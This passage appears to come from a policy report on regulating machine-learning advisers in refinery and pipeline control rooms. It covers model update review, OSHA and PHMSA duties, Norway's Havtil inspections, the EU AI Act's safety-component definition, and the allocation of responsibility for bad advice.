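OSHA's rule requires a company to address five matters before any change. Its wording appears to let a refinery address them once, in a single plan, for a narrow type of model update, provided that the company records each update and trains operators every time. The plan for a steam-dip model could allow retraining that keeps the same input readings, predicted event and operator message. It could also fix the replay set, the minimum recall and the length of the shadow run. A new input, a new recommendation or a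 different hosted model would need a separate review.

Plans for model updates are more limited for refineries than for device makers. FDA reviews a device maker's plan, and a significant departure from it will probably require a new application. Under the OSHA rule, a refinery would approve its own plan, so it would need a reviewer who does not answer to the project's sponsor.

A refinery also has fewer events to test on. Suppose the old and new versions disagree on one upset in ten. Engineers would need about 250 upsets to have an 80 percent chance of showing that an equally good new version is no more than five percentage points worse than the old one. A unit with 20 upsets a year would take more than 12 years to supply them. With a ten-point margin, engineers would need about 62 upsets, which would take about three years. Advance approval therefore makes sense for frequent events, especially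 if a vendor can pool records from several plants. Events such as an overfilled tower or a ruptured pipeline are too rare for anyone to tell whether an update had met the criteria.

### Will reviews freeze the model?

Engineers who maintain models may object that full review of every update takes so long that sites will stop updating and let their models drift. This objection is serious because a site that needs four months of meetings to approve a retrained model will probably retrain it once a year, and a plant can change a great deal in that time. People may also be tempted to call an update minor when procedures are heavy, to avoid them.

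Updating too often has a price as well. Suppose that drift costs a model one point of recall a month, and that retraining restores it. Suppose also that one update in 20 contains a hidden fault, such as a batch of mislabelled data, which costs 40 points for the three months it takes someone to find it. With an update every T months, the average loss in points of recall is

T/2 + 6/T

where the 6 comes from 0.05 × 40 × 3. Yearly updates lose 6.5 points on average, and so do monthly ones. Quarterly updates lose 3.5. If better testing cut the share of faulty updates from one in 20 to one in 100, monthly updates would lose only 1.7 points. These numbers are invented, but they show why replay and shadow running are a better use of effort than more signatures, since they find faults and software can do most of the work.

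Some models should stay frozen for long periods. An adviser for a rare event gains little from a few months of new data that contain no such event, and operators benefit from working with a model whose weaknesses they know. A frozen model still needs a check whenever the plant changes.

A site can also set an expiry date for each approved version, after which the adviser is removed from the console unless someone has reviewed it against recent data. If the review is late, the adviser disappears, which everyone notices, instead of staying in use while out of date. However, operators may lose its help just when a backlog has built up, for example after a long shutdown. The site can accept this only if its operators can still handle the unit without the adviser.

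## Regulators, legal duties and responsibility

Most of the checks a site could make on its adviser, such as shadow running or an expiry date, are voluntary. The American rules for refineries and pipelines do not mention machine learning, and Norway's are deliberately technology-neutral. But these rules cover hazards and the people who control them, so they apply to an adviser once a company relies on it to manage a hazard.

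### Advice under the US process safety rule

OSHA's rule puts its duties on the employer, whoever wrote the software. The hazard analysis has to cover the safeguards against each hazard, the consequences if they fail, and human factors. If a team counts the operator's response to a high level as a safeguard, and operators now rely on an adviser to find the cause, that safeguard can fail because the adviser gives a wrong message or none at all. The team must also consider past incidents at the site that could have been catastrophic, so the next five-yearly update should cover any incident in which an adviser's recommendation nearly caused a tower to overfill.

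Operating procedures have to give the safe limits, the consequences of going outside them and the steps for returning. If the adviser recommends a step that differs from the procedure, the operator has two conflicting instructions, and the company needs to decide in advance which takes priority. The company must also certify every year that its procedures are current and accurate, which would be hard to do if crews had stopped using one because the adviser was quicker.

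The employer has to record how it verified that each operator understood the training. An attendance sheet from a vendor's demonstration would not show understanding, but the operator's response to a simulated upset in which the adviser gives a wrong recommendation might.

The duty to investigate covers any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. The company has to start investigating within 48 hours, identify the contributing factors and keep the report for five years. If bad advice from the adviser may have contributed, investigators need its message, the readings behind it and the model version. A vendor may retire a hosted language model within those five years, so the company has to save these records itself.

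The rule does less to ensure that an adviser works. An employer must manage the change and its consequences, but does not have to prove the software's accuracy to anyone before switching it on.

### The pipeline controller's authority

Two nearly identical federal rules deal directly with pipeline control rooms. 49 CFR 195.446 covers hazardous liquids such as crude oil, and 49 CFR 192.631 covers gas. Both apply to companies whose controllers run pipelines through SCADA. Small gas distributors, and gas transmission companies without a compressor station, have to follow only the parts on fatigue and record-keeping.

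The regulations define a controller as a qualified person with "operational authority and accountability" for the remote operation of the line. Software cannot have that authority or accountability. The company must set out in writing what a controller may decide during normal operation and what the controller must do in an abnormal condition or emergency, even if someone else notices it first. Anyone who can direct or overrule a controller also needs a defined role and qualifications. At Marshall, the analysts who explained the leak alarms strongly influenced the decision to keep pumping. A machine learning adviser could gain similar influence without appearing in any list of roles.

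These rules define an alarm as an audible or visible signal to the controller that equipment or a process is outside safety-related limits set by the company. A leak model's message could fit that definition even if the vendor calls it an insight. Once a month, the company has to identify safety-related points that gave false alarms, had their alarms inhibited, or stayed on manually entered values for too long. At least once a year, it has to verify the alarm limits and review its whole alarm plan. Companies have a reason to class the model's messages as alerts instead, because doing so avoids these checks.

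Alerts still count towards the activity that the company directs to each controller. Each year, the company also has to monitor the content and volume of all that activity and make sure controllers have enough time to analyse and react to alarms. Ten models that together send seven false alerts a shift would add to that volume.

Training must include simulator or tabletop exercises in recognising abnormal conditions, and exercises with the other people who would help in an emergency. A company could use one of these to rehearse a leak that the adviser does not show. After a reportable accident, the company must review whether control room actions contributed, including the set-up and performance of the SCADA system, and add the lessons to its training. The company also bears any penalty, such as the fine PHMSA proposed over the Main Pass spill.

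### Norway's letter to its oil companies

Havtil made AI its main issue for 2025. At the launch, its head, Anne Myhrvold, said that the existing regulations suited AI fairly well but might lack references to good industry standards (Havtil, *Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor*).

On May 21, 2025 the agency wrote to offshore operators, rig owners and onshore plants. The letter, Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), creates no new duties. Havtil offers it as guidance, with examples of how existing regulations apply to AI. Several of them bear on a control room adviser:

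| Existing duty | What Havtil expects of an AI system |
|---|---|
| Qualify new technology | Test it against criteria that cover failures and accidents as well as normal operation |
| Keep barriers reliable and independent | Meet the same requirements if the AI is part of a barrier |
| Give operators correct, clear information | Show the system's limits and uncertainty, and let the user act quickly in a critical situation |
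| Keep control at all times | Provide enough competent staff to monitor and intervene |
| Document safe operation | Keep records of the data, training and testing, and show them to inspectors |
| Involve employees | Include users and elected representatives in developing and introducing the system |
| Maintain equipment | Find and correct failure modes and biases throughout the system's life |

A Norwegian plant that wanted a steam-dip model like Port Arthur's would therefore need to set written criteria for it, include upsets in its tests, and tell operators where it is weak. OSHA's rule has no equivalent qualification duty.

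Companies in Norway must choose the solutions that reduce risk best unless the cost is significantly disproportionate to the benefit. Shell's team used a similar test at Monaca to reject further engineering controls. But the Norwegian regulations also require a company that knows too little about a solution's effects to choose one that reduces the uncertainty. Havtil considers knowledge about AI in safety-related systems limited and says the precautionary principle must apply. This favours an adviser that leaves the alarms, the shutdown system and the operator's ordinary displays working as before.

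In Havtil's *AI requires a holistic perspective*, the regulator's head of process integrity, Torleif Husebø, distinguishes systems that affect safety indirectly, mostly decision support, from those connected directly to functions such as emergency shutdown. Most AI in the industry still affects safety indirectly. Husebø warns that drilling optimisation software is only a small step from having a safety-critical effect.

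### What Havtil's inspectors found

Three Havtil specialists, Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), drew on audits since 2018 and on meetings with oil companies and software suppliers. They met managers and developers who did not know that new technology needs to be qualified before use. Some projects consulted users late, or asked them mainly about normal operation. Projects often left out safety delegates, who represent the workforce. Some suppliers did not tell buyers when they changed a model, and it was sometimes unclear whether the supplier or the buyer would maintain it. Models might be 70, 80 or 90 percent accurate in testing, but the specialists saw little attention to how that accuracy would fall over time.

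They were also concerned about how much companies relied on human monitoring. Many experts and managers told them that a system would be safe because a person would always be there to step in. Parts of the industry seemed unaware of research showing that people lose track of the situation when they monitor a machine for long periods. Risk assessments tended to consider only one person working with each system, although several people may share a central control room.

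These are an inspector's observations, and the paper does not include a count of the projects with each weakness, so it cannot show how common they are. The specialists also met developers who understood major accidents well and were eager to qualify their products. But commercial pressure is strong. The specialists quote the chief executive of a major operating company, who thought the biggest risk with AI was not using it and wanted AI to monitor safety barriers.

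Havtil has since used its legal powers, though in drilling, not in control rooms. In December 2025 it audited automated drilling at Vår Energi, a Norwegian oil company. Havtil's *Risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations* (2026) reports serious breaches in how the company qualified the technology, analysed risk and handled departures from the rules. On February 5, 2026 Havtil ordered the company to set criteria for developing, testing and using the systems before putting them into operation.

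Equinor received a similar order over a drilling system called Novos. According to Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning*, the company had kept Novos at the maturity level "ready for first use" while using it on more facilities. Havtil called this a serious breach and gave Equinor until June 1, 2026 to show that Novos could meet the requirements. Equinor had ended its control room assistant project after simulator tests, so a company's strictness about qualification can vary between parts of its business. Drilling automation operates equipment, unlike an adviser, but the duty to qualify new technology covers both.

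Lootz's *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)* (2026), a presentation from February, lists many of the same faults, including unqualified systems, missing risk assessments and unclear plans for maintaining models.

### Incidents that leave no record

Since 1999 Havtil has tracked events in Norway's oil industry that could have led to a major accident, such as gas leaks and well control incidents. Companies have used investigations of these events to improve maintenance, procedures and drills. But in 2025 Havtil had received no reports of AI-related incidents, and nobody had set criteria for deciding what to report. Lootz and colleagues add that nobody had investigated an AI incident in the industry, in Norway or abroad.

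AI may have caused trouble even where incident records mention none. If an operator follows a wrong recommendation, sees the level rising and corrects it, the control system's log shows an ordinary upset. If the upset leads to a leak, investigators may blame a late response and never look at what the adviser displayed.

Bergh's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, a presentation to offshore regulators from several countries, describes an imagined drilling accident. An AI system fails to recognise an unusual kick, a surge of fluid from the rock into the well that can lead to a blowout, because it was trained on too few of them. Investigators who asked only whether the crew reacted in time would miss the gap in the training data.

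Better reporting could build on PHMSA's accident form for liquid pipelines, where operators state whether the line had leak detection software, whether the software was working, and whether its information helped to detect the spill. A few more questions would cover what an adviser displayed and when, which version was running, and what the controller did. Companies could log the same details when wrong or missing advice caused no harm, which would give them far more cases to learn from than accidents alone.

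### The EU AI Act and the meaning of "safety component"

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in critical infrastructure, which the Act limits to certain digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Because the list omits oil, an adviser in a refinery or on a crude oil pipeline seems to fall outside this category, however hazardous the site, while one on a gas transmission line may fall inside it.

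Lootz and colleagues expected the EU AI Act to treat offshore AI as high-risk, because energy production and transport count as critical infrastructure. The Act's wording supports that more clearly for gas than for oil, and only for AI used as a safety component. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 narrow the category further. Under these guidelines, a government must also have designated the company using the system as a critical entity under a separate law, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

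A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that an outside body must assess, such as some pressure equipment. Software that reads from a data historian and writes to a screen is unlikely to be part of such a product.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. The term now covers components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Software used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimisation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider determines the intended purpose, so a vendor has some room to present an adviser as an efficiency tool, though this is harder if its brochure promises fewer accidents.

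The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* leave open whether a leak adviser for a gas pipeline is high-risk. In these examples, software that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline is not high-risk, because the existing safety systems work independently. Software that warns an electricity grid's control centre of an outage is not high-risk either, because it is one precaution among several and a person decides what to do. But software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as shutdown procedures, is high-risk. A leak adviser resembles the outage warning because a controller makes the decision, but it also resembles the anomaly detector because the decision is whether to shut down.

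The Commission argues that a false outage warning does not itself create an outage. It does not discuss missed warnings, which can be more dangerous if operators have learned to assume that all is well when the software gives no warning. Since the new definition includes systems whose failure endangers people, evidence that controllers rely on an adviser could help to classify it as high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not rule out high-risk status.

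Article 14 of the Act requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum standard for how well operators must catch mistakes. A company might argue that a training session on automation bias is enough, although only a trial with wrong advice would show whether its operators catch mistakes. Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, including those in which a malfunction contributed only indirectly to a death. Providers of advisers outside the high-risk category have no such duty.

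The main duties for high-risk systems start on December 2, 2027 for critical infrastructure and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. The original date for critical infrastructure was August 2, 2026. Systems already in service are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a vendor that puts one into service before the deadline can keep selling that design afterwards. This gives vendors a reason to leave the design unchanged. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change. According to a recital in the original Act, a significant change means much the same as a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance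 or changes the system's purpose. But an adviser from before the deadline may never have had such an assessment.

### Britain, Washington and the Chemical Safety Board

Britain's approach is close to Norway's. Britain's general safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and the COMAH regulations add duties for major-hazard sites. The Health and Safety Executive applies this law to AI and expects a risk assessment for any use that affects safety. A British refinery would therefore have to assess the risks of its adviser, even though the EU would probably not class the same software as high-risk.

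The United States has been moving towards fewer rules on AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called on agencies to identify regulations that unnecessarily hinder AI and to revise or repeal them. The closest federal guidance for control room advisers, the December 2025 principles on AI in operational technology, is voluntary.

*Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026) reported in June that the administration had also asked Congress to abolish the Chemical Safety Board. Ten days before the article appeared, a chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 workers. The board has kept working, and published its report on the Monaca explosion in 2026.

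The administration argues that the board duplicates work that EPA and OSHA can do. Both agencies investigate accidents, but mainly to find out whether a company broke their rules. At Monaca, OSHA's work led to a fine, while the board explained why the company's controls had all failed together. Almost everything the public knows about the Toledo alarm flood comes from the board. The board can also send recommendations to bodies outside the site, as it did when it asked ISA to set targets for alarm floods.

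If the Chemical Safety Board closed, an accident in which an adviser misled a refinery crew might lead to a citation and a private settlement, and other refineries would learn little from it. Pipeline operators would be better able to learn from such accidents, because a separate agency, the NTSB, investigates pipeline accidents.

### Who answers for bad advice

Vendors often describe their advisers as having "a human in the loop", meaning that a person approves the advice or can override it. Equinor's Jan Tore Ludvigsen supports human control and welcomes the EU's requirement for it. But in an interview with the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, he objects to technology companies that call a product suitable for safety-critical work provided that people monitor it. He says this transfers responsibility to the end user. Because people are poor at monitoring, the vendor is relying on a weak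 safeguard that someone else must provide.

Honeywell's guidance at Port Arthur shows how responsibility could shift from the vendor to the refinery and its operators. After an accident, Honeywell could point out that the refinery's own experts had approved the message and that an operator had chosen to follow it.

The argument for leaving responsibility with the user is that someone must be able to reject the advice, and they will take that power seriously only if they answer for the result. Companies would have less reason to test the software, and operators less reason to check its advice, if they could blame the vendor or the machine for a bad recommendation. The law mostly follows this reasoning. OSHA places duties on the employer, Havtil holds companies responsible for their use of AI, and US pipeline rules make accountability part of the controller's job.

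This argument is convincing for companies, which decide whether to buy an adviser, how many units each operator runs and which automatic shutdowns back up the advice. It is much weaker for the person at the console, because accountability does not give an operator more information or time. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, note that it can take 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. At Monaca the gas ignited after six minutes. With a 12-minute warning of a steam dip, a 10-minute response would leave two minutes for the steam load to come down.

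Blame can also make oversight worse. After an accident, the software's log will show whether the operator followed bad advice or ignored good advice. Ignoring a correct warning is probably harder to defend, so a nervous operator has a reason to follow the software's advice. Fear of punishment also discourages people from reporting near misses, and the industry has no record of AI incidents to learn from. Johnsen and Park point to aviation's "just culture", in which staff are not punished for honest mistakes consistent with their training but still answer for gross negligence and wilful violations.

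They also prefer the term "meaningful human control" to the EU's "human oversight". They use it to mean that people can control the whole system of humans, technology and organisation well enough to avoid accidents, given human limitations. An operator with a working override button but no time to use it would not have meaningful control.

Responsibility could be divided according to who can correct each weakness. The vendor knows how it trained the model and where the model failed in tests, so it should disclose this and announce every change. The EU's 2026 regulation partly requires this for high-risk systems. If another company turns a product into a high-risk system, the original provider must share the product's known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may make that change. A disclaimer can therefore still shift the burden to the buyer.

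The company using the adviser should be accountable for whether its operators can check the advice in time. Operators should be accountable for using sound judgement with the information they had at the time, and they should be free to stop the process without fear of reprisal. Enbridge's controllers had that freedom at Marshall, but they still restarted the ruptured line.
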